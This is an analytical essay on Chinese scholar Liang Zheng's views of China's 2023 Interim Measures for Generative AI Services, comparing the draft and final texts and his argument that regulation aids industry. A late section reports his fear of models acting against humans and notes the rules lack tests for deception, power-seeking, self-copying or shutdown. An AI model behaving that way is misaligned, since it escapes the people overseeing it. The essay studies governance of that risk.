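# Liang Zheng on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

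## Liang Zheng and the regulation he commented on

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on technology policy and the governance of artificial intelligence. In August 2023 he commented briefly on a new Chinese regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. In their paper *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the legal researchers Sun and Zeng call the measures China's first binding regulation of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Liang saw the measures as a move to a more flexible way of governing. In a March 2024 interview he argued, also briefly, that regulation helps the AI industry develop.

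Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) lists Liang Zheng as its vice dean, a professor at the university's School of Public Policy and Management, and deputy director of Tsinghua's research centre for China's science and technology policy. When his school republished his March 2024 interview with CGTN (2024), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, it also listed him as director of a research centre for AI governance. He was still vice dean of I-AIIG in October 2025. The institute's dean is Xue Lan, whom the newsletter Pekingnology counts among China's most prominent scholars of AI governance.

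All of these are university posts, and Liang does not speak for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that drafted the Interim Measures. But Chinese ministries often ask professors at schools like his for advice, and the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) sorts the institute's research into government projects, company projects and work of its own choosing. The institute and Alibaba together produced *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a policy report on global AI governance and China's approach to it. Alibaba offers its own AI models to the Chinese public, so the regulation applies to it. A scholar in Liang's position tends to know how officials think and has reasons to phrase any criticism gently. His remarks are fairly good evidence of how people close to Chinese policymaking understood the regulation, but weaker evidence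 of how well it works.

### From ChatGPT to Order No. 15

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Chen (2023) in *超越 ChatGPT*, the chatbot passed a million users within five days and a hundred million in under two months. Chinese companies rushed to release their own systems. By spring 2023, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, China had an array of domestic models for text, pictures, audio, video and code.

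On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation of 21 articles. It accepted public comments until 10 May (China Daily, 2023). Companies and lawyers also stated their views publicly, and Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, used those statements to get some idea of what the formal comments probably contained.

The comment period was still open when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, met on 28 April. At the meeting, Xi Jinping called for attention to general-purpose AI, a good environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. The CAC later listed this instruction first among its reasons for making the regulation, in a set of answers to reporters' questions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. The CAC also said that generative AI had brought false information, misuse of personal data, data-security problems and bias along with its economic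 promise, and that several existing laws needed detailed rules to carry them out.

The CAC approved the final text at an internal meeting on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. Publication took another seven weeks. The order that carries the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), bears the date 10 July, the number 15 and the names of the heads of seven bodies:

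- the CAC
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security
- the National Radio and Television Administration

The CAC had issued the April draft alone. It deals mainly with online content and data, whereas several of the bodies that had joined it by July exist to develop Chinese industry and science. Their involvement may help explain why the final text was milder than the draft, but it is not known who made which changes.

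The CAC posted the Interim Measures on its website on 13 July, at a time when the government was showing support for business. Jia and Wang (2023) pointed out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that one day earlier, Premier Li Qiang had publicly shown support for the big technology companies, and the National Development and Reform Commission had endorsed a number of their projects. The regulation, which now had 24 articles, took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

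### The two earlier rules

The CAC already had two rules that covered part of this ground, and the Interim Measures lean on both.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms date from 31 December 2021 and took effect in March 2022. They deal mainly with software that decides what a person sees online, such as news feeds and rankings. They also cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content, according to *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(五)*, a white paper from the Chinese law firm Guantao. The provisions set up a register in which certain companies must file details of their algorithms. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm in that register.

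The provisions on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make text, images, audio and similar content. Public scandals over face-swapping and other deepfakes had prompted the CAC to act. Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers providers to these provisions for how to label generated images and video.

That definition is broad enough to cover chatbots, yet the CAC wanted another regulation only three months later. One specialist in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on the April draft, was also struck by the speed and saw a major difference in the treatment of training data, the material from which a model learns, which the deep synthesis provisions mention only briefly but the draft covered in its own article. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating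 General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* puts more weight on the technology. Language models soon proved useful for far more than synthetic pictures and human avatars, so rules written with those in mind were no longer enough. The two explanations are compatible, since a regulator that expects one model to serve many industries has good reason to examine its training data.

### "Departmental rule" and "interim"

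The Interim Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), the kind of legislation that ministries and similar bodies issue within their own fields. Departmental rules rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Those regulations rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and the constitution ranks above them all. A departmental rule is binding, but it is meant to implement higher-ranking legislation. Without a basis in a law or a State Council act, it may not reduce the rights of citizens and organisations or add to their duties. Courts reviewing an official decision must apply laws and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, so judges have some room to disregard a rule that conflicts with a higher text.

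Because the Measures rank low, they rely on higher-ranking legislation. Article 1 names four parent laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. Under Article 21, officials punishing a breach must look first to laws and administrative regulations. If those contain no suitable provision, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

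The word "interim" (暂行) in the regulation's title was missing from the April draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Slaughter and May observes in *Full steam ahead* that the addition suggests the authorities may update the text. Even so, the Interim Measures have had full legal force since 15 August 2023, and Article 24 gives no end date. Chinese "interim" legislation can also last for decades. The interim regulations on real estate tax, for example, go back to 1986. The label fits Liang's picture of a flexible regulator, but is only weak evidence for that picture.

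In July 2026, the Xinhua reporters Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still counted the special rules on deep synthesis and generative AI among the main parts of China's system in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*. They listed these rules beside the newly amended Cybersecurity Law, which now covers AI and ranks above them.

### The basic terms

The CAC restated its main definitions for reporters in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. "Generative AI technology" covers models and related technology that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The definition does not depend on a model's size or method, so it includes a small image generator as well as a large chatbot.

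A "provider" is an organisation or individual that uses such technology to offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. The definition therefore covers companies that sell access to a model for other firms to build into their own products, even if no consumer visits the seller's website. A "user", under Article 22, is an organisation or individual that generates content with the service.

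The regulation applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model, or uses one internally, is exempt as long as the public has no access to it. This exemption covers a great deal of research, so it bears directly on any claim that the regulation leaves room for innovation. News publishing, film-making and artistic work may fall under separate state rules. The regulation also covers foreign services offered in the mainland. If one breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have the relevant bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

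Two phrases from Article 3 appear in nearly every discussion of the regulation. "Inclusive and prudent supervision" (包容审慎, *baorong shenshen*) means giving a new industry room to develop while watching its risks. China's premier had already used the phrase in the government's 2017 work report, when the new industries in question included bicycle-sharing and other internet businesses. "Classified and graded supervision" (分类分级) means setting stricter or lighter rules according to the type of service and its level of risk. In its answers, the CAC repeats both phrases without explaining what either requires, and Article 16 leaves the grading to rules or guidelines that the ministries had yet to write.

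"Filing" (备案, *bei'an*) means registering something with the authorities, and Article 17 mentions it only for algorithms. Filing a generative AI service itself is a separate procedure, which is part of how officials have applied the regulation.

### What Liang has said, and where

Four public statements by Liang bear on the regulation or on AI governance more widely.

- 30 August 2023, *Science and Technology Daily*, reported paraphrase. Gong (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, gives his view of the Interim Measures in a single sentence with no quotation marks. I-AIIG republished the article on its own website in September.
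- 4 March 2024, CGTN, interview. Guo (2024), in *Tech Talk*, quotes him directly and at some length, beside a video of about six and a half minutes. The subject is AI regulation in general.
- February 2025, *China Daily*, article. A Tsinghua page summarises it in Chinese, under the heading China Daily's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025). It concerns China's part in global AI governance.
- October 2025, CGTN, remarks in a special television programme. CGTN's *Expert* (2025) reports what he said there about China's Global Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal.

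Only the August 2023 sentence mentions the Interim Measures by name. The English wording is Gong's, and it is impossible to tell whether "flexible" was Liang's own word. The sentence appeared in *Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, one of the seven bodies behind the regulation, so harsh criticism there two weeks after the regulation took effect would have been surprising. No comment by Liang on the April draft has been found from the months when its wording could still change. He may have had the draft in mind when he spoke of flexibility, but Gong's sentence does not mention it.

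Readers can easily mistake other people's words for Liang's. Most of Gong's article consists of the views of Yin Ximing, an assistant professor of innovation management at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who praised the regulation's "registration system" and called it a shift towards "a service-oriented government". Gong then reports that Liang "also thinks" the measures reflect a change of governance. In the CGTN piece, the description of the Interim Measures near the end is Guo's own.

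A similar confusion could arise from Cai's article on the April draft, *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*, which appeared in the *South China Morning Post* and was reprinted by *The Star* on 25 April 2023. The Tsinghua scholar who comments in it on the place of AI in the fourth industrial revolution is Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, not Liang. Cai attributes the line about dancing in shackles to unnamed analysts, so it is not evidence of Liang's opinion either.

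## Whether the final text is more flexible than the April draft

Two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, Liang told *Science and Technology Daily* that they reflect a change in governance. In Gong's paraphrase, regulators have turned to "a more flexible method" because the effects of such a powerful technology are hard to predict. Gong doesn't say what the method is more flexible than. The April draft is a good comparison because it covers the same technology, came only three months before the final text and is available in full.

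In the same article, Yin Ximing separately claims that registration points to a "service-oriented government" because it leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety. Comparing the two texts gives this argument little support. Article 6 of the draft already required providers to file their algorithms, so registration was not new in July 2023. Registration is also demanding. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, companies have to put thousands of sensitive questions to a model before they release it.

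### What "flexible" can mean

A flexible rule sets an aim and leaves providers some choice about how to reach it. If providers must "take effective measures" to improve accuracy, a company with a medical chatbot and a company with a poetry generator can take different measures. A lenient rule requires less or carries a lighter penalty. Halving a fine is lenient, but it doesn't give providers any more choice about how to comply. Rules graded by risk can be rigid within each grade. "Agile" regulation is regulation that officials can revise quickly, however strict it is at any one moment.

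Chinese officials use the catchphrase *xiao, kuai, ling* ("small, fast, flexible"), which combines several of these ideas. As Sheehan explains it, the government issues narrow regulations quickly, builds on the tools of earlier ones, and often leaves the details to technical standards that companies, researchers and officials work out together. Leaving the details to standards comes closest to Liang's word and also fits his reason, since a regulator who cannot predict a technology's effects has grounds to settle them later.

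Companies do not always gain from this flexibility. If nobody has defined "effective measures", officials can decide afterwards that a provider's measures were not effective. A strict but precise rule is sometimes easier to comply with.

### The changes, article by article

Published summaries of the revision disagree on several details, so the article numbers below come from the draft and the final text themselves. Huang and colleagues reproduce the draft in Chinese beside their translation, and the final text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's version.

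| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures | Main kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Article 2: no explicit exemption | Article 2: exempt if the public gets no service | Clearer, perhaps more lenient |
| Accuracy of output | Article 4(4): content must be true and accurate | Article 4(5): effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability | More flexible |
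| Training data | Article 7(4): providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7(4): effective measures to improve quality and enhance the same four properties | More flexible |
| Security assessment | Article 6: all generative AI services for the public | Article 17: services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public | Graded by risk |
| Real-name registration | Article 9: providers must ask users for their real identity | No such article | More lenient on paper |
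| Retraining after bad output | Article 15: within three months | Article 14: no deadline | More flexible |
| Fines | Article 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no higher law sets a penalty | Article 21: no fine of its own | More lenient |

The changes on accuracy and training data fit Liang's description best. In DigiChina's forum on the draft, Kimball Chen objected that language models learn patterns from text and do not check whether a statement is true. The legal scholar Kawashima (2025) points out in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, that a strict reading of draft Article 4(4) would have banned all "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. No company could have met that standard. Sun and Zeng describe the revision as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct, under which a provider has to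 show that it took suitable steps and a false answer is not automatically a breach.

Other parts of the training rules became tighter. Article 7(1) now requires providers to use foundation models, as well as data, from lawful sources. Article 8 of the draft covered labelling by humans, but the final version covers data labelling in general and adds a duty to assess its quality.

Specialists disagree about how much the security assessment rule changed. Kawashima treats Article 17 as a continuation of the draft's rule, while Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, see a modest narrowing. The wording supports the Han Kun lawyers, since the draft covered every generative AI service for the public and Article 17 covers only those that can influence public opinion. But the Measures do not define which services those are, and a general chatbot with millions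 of users would be hard to leave out. Jia and Wang note that Article 17 lacks the draft's explicit requirement to do the assessment before launch. However, it refers to other state provisions on security assessment, so the omission alone does not allow providers to launch first.

Ending real-name registration is a smaller concession than it looks, because Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already obliges network operators to ask for users' identities, and a departmental rule cannot cancel a duty that a law imposes. Jia and Wang concluded on the day of publication that people could technically now use the services anonymously. Kawashima sees no great change where the Cybersecurity Law applies, because of Article 24. Duan and colleagues are more cautious and expect the duty to survive for some services. They suggest that regulators dropped the article because chatbots converse with one person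 instead of publishing to many, and because a company that supplies a model through a programming interface often cannot practically check who the final user is.

The three-month deadline mattered more. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that the deadline would have forced companies to retrain models outside their normal development cycles, including old models they still supported, and that this would have been especially hard for developers of open-source models. The same article presents retraining as only one option under the final text, but this was already so in April, because draft Article 15 named retraining as an example of a suitable method. The final text removed the deadline and narrowed the requirement from any output that breached the regulation to "unlawful content".

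Li Aijun, one of three commentators in Huanqiu's *财经三人谈* (2023), compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that protects companies from liability if they follow certain steps. The comparison goes too far, because Article 14 lists what a provider must do on finding unlawful content but grants no immunity for doing it. Under Article 9, the provider still bears the responsibility of a producer of online content.

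The draft's maximum fine was worth about 14,000 US dollars at the time, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu. The draft also let officials terminate a service permanently, while Article 21 of the final text allows only suspension. Dropping the fines and the termination power made the measures more lenient, but this has little to do with flexibility, and the penalties in the parent laws still apply.

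A few smaller changes also favoured providers. Draft Article 10 required measures against overreliance and addiction for all users, and the final version requires them only for minors. Draft Article 11 banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed. The final version drops that ban, although it forbids collecting unnecessary personal information.

### What stayed strict, and what is new

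The political content rules hardly loosened. Article 4(1) of the draft required generated content to "reflect" the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of values such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. This duty fell only on providers. Article 4(1) of the Measures requires both providers and users of generative AI services to "uphold" these values. Both versions ban content that promotes subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The Measures also ban content that harms national security, national interests, the national image or social stability.

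The final text also drops one of the vaguest items, content that "may upset economic order or social order", and ties the whole list to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. Kawashima thinks this makes the rules more predictable. It does, but the listed content is still banned, and providers have no more choice about it than they had in April.

The list of forbidden grounds of discrimination in Article 4(2) shows why summaries need checking. Jia and Wang wrote that the draft mentioned only race, nationality and gender and that the final text added many more. Those three grounds come from draft Article 12, a separate provision on discriminatory output. Draft Article 4(2) already named race, ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age and occupation. Han Kun's (2023) marked-up comparison of the two versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, shows that regulators only deleted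 "race" and added "health" in this list. Both lists are open-ended, so the deletion probably makes little legal difference.

The final text adds some duties. A provider that finds unlawful content must now report it to the authorities as well as remove it. Draft Article 19 required providers to suspend or cut off users who behaved unlawfully, whereas Article 14 of the final text lets them choose between a warning, restricted functions, suspension and termination. Providers must also keep records and report the case. This makes the provision both more flexible and more intrusive than the draft.

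Readers also disagree about inspections. Draft Article 17 required providers to supply information about their training data, labelling rules and basic algorithms when regulators asked for it. Duan and colleagues count its deletion as a relief. But most of the duty reappears in Article 19 of the final text, which requires providers to explain these matters during an inspection and to give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng take this to mean handing over the actual data and algorithms, which would be stricter than the draft. The wording does not clearly go that far, but inspectors could cite it to request them. Article 19 also protects companies by requiring inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential.

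Article 20, on blocking foreign services that break Chinese rules, is not in the draft. Sun and Zeng connect it with people in China who bypassed foreign companies' own restrictions, for instance by buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao. They note that Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law contains a similar power, so Article 20 mostly spells out for generative AI what the authorities could already do.

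### An unreleased model and a staff-only tool

Under the April draft, a university laboratory that trained a language model and never let outsiders use it probably had no concrete duties, but its lawyers could not have been sure. In the English translation by Huang and colleagues, draft Article 2 applies to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products and also to services for the public, which would seem to include the laboratory. But the Chinese sentence can be read as a single condition, covering only those who develop or use such products *in order to* serve the public, and Kawashima reads it this way. Helen Toner, one of the translators, observed in DigiChina's forum that the other articles address providers and so would seem to leave research out.

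Article 2 of the Measures removes the doubt by explicitly exempting such work. This exemption was new, but the words "to the public", which The China Project calls an important addition, were already in the draft.

The exemption lasts only while the model stays inside the laboratory. If the laboratory later opens it to the public, it becomes a provider, and Article 7 covers the original training as well as later adjustments. A laboratory that may later release its model therefore has good reason to collect its data lawfully from the start. Other rules can apply before release. Kawashima describes trial measures on ethics review, issued by ten government bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology and in force since December 2023. They require an additional expert review for the development of models that can mobilise public opinion.

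An insurance company might give its employees a chatbot for summarising claims and never show it to customers. Under the draft, its lawyers would have faced the same uncertainty about "use", and would also have been unsure whether employees count as "the public". The lawyers Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan wrote in DigiChina's forum that the draft left unclear whether it covered services for businesses. The final text plainly exempts the insurer. Duan and colleagues believe this eased the worries of many companies that wanted such tools to make their staff more efficient.

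The position of the insurer's supplier is less certain. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a way of providing a service, but a firm that sells only to other businesses may not be serving the public. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and supply between organisations. The opinion suggests how the regulator sees the issue, but it is not binding. The insurer loses its exemption if it offers the same chatbot to customers on its website.

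### Why the regulators changed the draft

The CAC has never publicly explained why it changed particular articles. Its answers to reporters in July 2023 described the final rules and did not discuss the draft. Any explanation has to rest on timing and on how closely the changes match what people had asked for.

By that standard, the evidence for the influence of industry and experts is good. Kawashima cites a conference at Renmin University about two weeks after the draft appeared. Wu Mengyi, a Baidu vice-president, said there that demanding accurate output conflicted with how the technology works, and that regulators should at first concentrate on unlawful uses. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, similarly objected to blanket demands for truthful data and output. The final text softened these provisions. Singer and Sheehan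 (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that scholars held roundtables and published specific suggestions, many of which the final version reflected, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The changes closely match the comments, though none of this proves which comment led to which change.

It is also plausible that more ministries were involved, though the number of signatures is weak evidence, since the CAC had issued its two earlier algorithm rules jointly with other bodies too. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology were new signatories, while the industry and public security ministries had signed both earlier rules. The commission's name came directly after the CAC's, and Singer and Sheehan note that the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The new Article 16 also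 recognises each ministry's authority in its own field. However, no record of the negotiations is public.

The Politburo's April instruction on general-purpose AI, which put innovation ahead of risk, probably helped both groups. Kawashima thinks it was very likely meant to steer the revision. The CAC later featured the instruction prominently, which supports that view, although the published sentence does not mention the draft.

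Singer and Sheehan discuss the revision in the context of growth of only 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment that reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, American restrictions on chip exports, and the shock of finding that Chinese companies had fallen behind ChatGPT. These pressures explain why leaders were willing to give up some control, but they explain the timing less well, because the economy was already weak and ChatGPT already famous when the CAC published its strict draft in April. The comments, the Politburo's instruction and the bargaining between ministries came after the draft, so they are more likely to be the immediate cause.

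This history gives less support to Liang's own reason, the unpredictable impact of generative AI. The critics at Renmin University were complaining about a predictable problem, that language models make mistakes and no provider could guarantee otherwise. Unpredictability better explains Article 16, under which ministries are to write graded rules for particular industries once they have seen how those industries use the technology.

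## Whether regulation helps the AI industry develop

In an early 2024 CGTN interview, Liang argued that regulation helps AI companies and does not hold the industry back. He was talking about AI regulation in general, but the Interim Measures are the obvious test of his argument because they were then China's most important rules on generative AI.

### The "red line" argument

Liang told Guo that people may see regulation as restricting AI, but the industry's development is riskier "if there is no such red line". He acknowledged that companies had complained that they were already developing slowly and that new norms would slow them further. He replied that the risks need a solution, and that regulations and standards help the industry "develop better".

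His argument has three steps:

1. Without a red line, the industry's own development is riskier.
2. Rules reduce that risk.
3. So rules do not slow development but help it.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone. A speed limit, for example, makes driving safer but also slower. Liang also needs the premise that the trouble rules prevent would have hurt the industry more than compliance does, but he doesn't state it in the published remarks. Developing better is also different from developing as fast as before. An industry that grew a little more slowly, with fewer scandals, might still count as developing better, so that claim is easier to defend than the claim that regulation "will not slow" development. The latter is Guo's paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Liang says only that rules are "not restricting" the industry.

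Whether the first premise is true depends on which risk Liang meant, which he doesn't specify. Harmful products could drive customers away. For investors in Chinese technology, though, the state has also been a serious risk. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 wiped more than a trillion US dollars off the value of big Chinese technology companies. In November 2020, four regulators published draft rules on online lending, and the next day the financial technology company Ant Group had to suspend its share offering. Companies can plan around limits they know in advance, which is a good argument for a red line, although much of the danger it removes comes from the authorities themselves.

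The second premise holds for some rules better than others. Limits on keeping users' personal data plausibly reduce a real risk. Zhang points out, however, that the Interim Measures forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when training models but do not define what counts as infringement, which gives companies little guidance. Asia Society notes that the Measures ban discrimination without requiring outside audits, so companies check their own compliance.

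The complaints Liang mentioned were partly justified. At a seminar on the April draft, the legal scholar Xu Ke objected that developers could hardly ensure that all their training data was lawful. Wang Liming, one of the drafters of China's civil code, believed strict liability would hinder the technology. He proposed borrowing from medical law, which can reduce liability for unavoidable flaws. The regulators then softened the draft, but providers still have to pay for data checks, complaint systems and, in many cases, a security assessment.

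Political filtering is also expensive, but the Interim Measures are not the main reason companies do it. Zhang retells a joke from Chinese technology circles that companies must teach machines how not to speak as well as how to speak. She connects the joke with the Measures, but her source is a *New York Times* article from February 2023, two months before the draft Measures appeared. By her count, the authorities have issued more than 30 regulations on online content since 2011. Even without the Measures, a Chinese chatbot company would have had to filter its output. A fair test of Liang's claim therefore compares the Measures with those older rules rather than with no rules.

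### What "equal emphasis" settles

Article 3 of the Interim Measures contains a principle close to Liang's position. It commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security", in the English translation published by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety.

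Under this principle, the industry's growth is partly the regulators' responsibility. Article 16 directs ministries to improve their methods so that supervision is compatible with innovation. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, shared computing resources and public training data. The Future of Privacy Forum considers Articles 3, 5 and 6 pro-business. But Article 3 is addressed to the state and gives companies no rights, and no article lets a provider challenge a decision on the ground that an official gave too little weight to development.

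Article 3 also does not settle what happens when the two aims conflict. Suppose a company can release a chatbot today, or spend three more months making forbidden political answers rarer. Equal emphasis does not determine how much rarer those answers would have to become to justify the delay. An official has to decide, because the Measures do not rank the two aims or provide a test of proportionality, and the content bans in Article 4 have no exception for innovation.

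The formula is also slightly at odds with Liang's argument, because if every rule helped the industry, a regulator would have nothing to balance. Liang told CGTN that China takes a balanced view of AI development, so he presumably accepts that some rules hinder the industry, but he gave no example.

### A deliberate slowdown or a signal to invest

In *A Red Flag?*, a note in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Abiri and Huang (2023) argue that Chinese regulators may well have wanted to slow generative AI, mainly for domestic political reasons. They see a pattern in which Chinese officials tolerated internet companies that tested legal limits, then turned to prevention as the companies went further. They think regulators chose prevention early for generative AI because its ability to produce endless realistic text threatens the Party's control of information.

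Their legal argument is about liability. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a producer of online content. The Measures require "effective measures" on several points, and Abiri and Huang say that Chinese law often judges effectiveness by results. Their example is the law on noise pollution, under which anyone who emits noise must take effective measures to reduce it. The Measures also don't exempt a provider that took proper care. Providers therefore have good reason to be extremely cautious, and Abiri and Huang infer that regulators intended this.

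That inference is weak, because regulators who simply wanted control over content and accepted some delay would have imposed much the same duties. Abiri and Huang themselves acknowledge that the final text relaxed the standards for accuracy and exempted work that doesn't serve the public. They also suggest that the rules on foreign services may protect Chinese companies from competition, which would do little to slow those companies down.

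They disagree with Liang about the effect of regulation but agree that unregulated development is dangerous. They welcome the slowdown because they hope it will interrupt an international "race to the bottom". Liang could answer that some delay before release is part of better development, but he would then have to give up the claim that regulation does not slow the industry at all.

Zhang reads the same regulation as encouragement. She borrows the legal theorist Richard McAdams's idea that laws have "expressive" power, meaning that, apart from any punishment, they influence people by giving them information and helping them coordinate. Chinese officials and judges answer to their superiors and watch closely for policy changes. Ministries often disagree in public, so a text they negotiate and issue together is more believable than a speech. When investors saw how much less strict the final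 version was than the draft, they could conclude that the supporters of growth had gained more influence. The Measures also gave local governments and industry associations common aims, such as pooling data and computing power.

In her view the public gets little protection in return, because the Measures largely repeat existing law. She notes that eleven companies received approval to launch their services about two weeks after the rules took effect. She also admits that the Measures' interim status weakens the signal of long-term commitment.

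Zhang therefore agrees with Liang that the Measures help the industry, but she thinks they help because they are lenient, not because they make AI safer, which undermines his second premise. She expects the leniency to cause trouble later, since the Measures leave out internal and business uses, competing companies neglect safety, and Chinese authorities have often reacted late to a crisis. Liang himself warns about development without a red line, and Zhang considers the line in the Measures too faint. Liang could reply that a flexible regulator can tighten the rules later, or that telling investors where the state stands already reduces a risk. The point about investors is a good one, but reducing their risk does not protect the public.

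The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Abiri and Huang concentrate on the duties about content while Zhang gives more weight to everything else. In Asia Society's account, which combines the two, the government puts control of information first, requires less of providers in advance on other risks, and otherwise has an "innovation bias". This fits the text better than the view that the rules generally slow the industry down or that they are generally lenient.

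### What the success of Chinese models can prove

Chinese AI companies have done well since the Measures took effect. In their 2024 policy report, I-AIIG and Alibaba said that Alibaba's Qwen2, a model that anyone can download, performed better overall than Meta's Llama 3. Alibaba was praising its own product, but Chinese companies have since come to make the best open models in the world. This record is hard to reconcile with a severe and lasting slowdown, so it counts against Abiri and Huang's account of China stepping back from rapid AI development.

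The industry's growth is weak evidence for Liang's view that regulation helps, because nobody can observe the same industry without the Interim Measures. The rules may have helped, they may have been too light to matter, or they may have done some harm that other forces outweighed. Zhang reports that the science ministry approved 25 public computing platforms in 2023, and that at least 17 city governments promised start-ups vouchers towards the cost of computing. American export restrictions also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Most of the Measures did not affect developers while they trained and tested models, before offering them to the public.

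A comparison within China would be more informative. If public chatbots regularly launched months later than equally capable tools for businesses, the approval process would be a likely cause. Liang's view would be supported if investors put more money into companies whose duties were clear.

### The "black box" and the zoo

Later in the interview, Liang described a different kind of danger, that a model "may act against human beings". He called the inner workings of large models a "black box". He considered this an "uncontrollable risk" because science cannot yet explain AI's emergent abilities, which appear in large models without anyone having designed them. He compared telling such a system what is good for us to telling a monkey what it should do. Since you can't communicate with it, he said, you can only put it in a zoo or restrict it.

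The comparison explains why Liang wants compulsory limits, but it gives less reason to think they would work. Zookeepers can confine a monkey because they are far more intelligent than it is. People who fear losing control of AI often fear that humans will not remain more intelligent than AI.

The Interim Measures do little to keep dangerous AI models under control. Article 4 covers forbidden content, discrimination, intellectual property, unfair competition, other people's rights and the reliability of output. Articles 7 and 8 cover training data and its labelling. Articles 9 to 15 cover, among other things, responsibility for content, users' personal information, overreliance by minors, labels on synthetic images and complaints. No article requires a provider to test whether a model deceives people, seeks power or copies itself, or to show that it can shut the model down.

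A few provisions come closer to addressing systems that evade control. Article 14 requires providers to stop generating illegal content once they discover it, which helps against bad output but not against such a system. Article 17 requires security assessments, but Zhang finds that these focus on information control and neglect other aspects of safety. Article 19 requires providers to explain their algorithms to inspectors. If Liang is right about the black box, a provider can explain how it trained a model but not fully why the model behaves as it does. Article 2 exempts models that the public cannot use, so the Measures would not apply to a dangerous system that stayed inside a laboratory.

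Liang's most alarming reason for regulation is the danger of losing control of AI. He never told CGTN that the Measures solve this problem, so he is not being inconsistent, but the danger gives little support to this particular regulation. It does not address a company's complaint about the cost of political filtering.

The report by I-AIIG and Alibaba also discusses loss of control, warning of unforeseeable and possibly catastrophic results if people connect models they do not fully understand to cars or robots. Yet it urges governments not to regulate too early and concludes that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. In the interview, Liang presented rules as a condition of healthy development, whereas the report relies on development to solve the problem of risk. Two Alibaba employees and two members of I-AIIG wrote the report. Liang was one of its two reviewers, so its conclusions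 are not evidence of his opinion.

### Liang's later remarks

Liang's 2025 statements were mostly about international governance. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) named deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons among the risks of AI. According to Tsinghua's Chinese summary of the article, existing governance cannot keep up with increasingly autonomous models and needs to become more adaptable. He gave a similar reason for a flexible method in 2023. In October 2025 he again mentioned the uncertainty of rapid technological change and praised "balance in policymaking". But CGTN reports this as a comment on a diplomatic initiative and on countries with diverging interests, so we can infer almost nothing from it about his view of China's domestic rules.

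In a keynote at an online conference on 17 April 2026, Liang said that China had moved towards a more "institutionalized, scenario-based, and systematic model", according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). He also said that AI governance "requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention".

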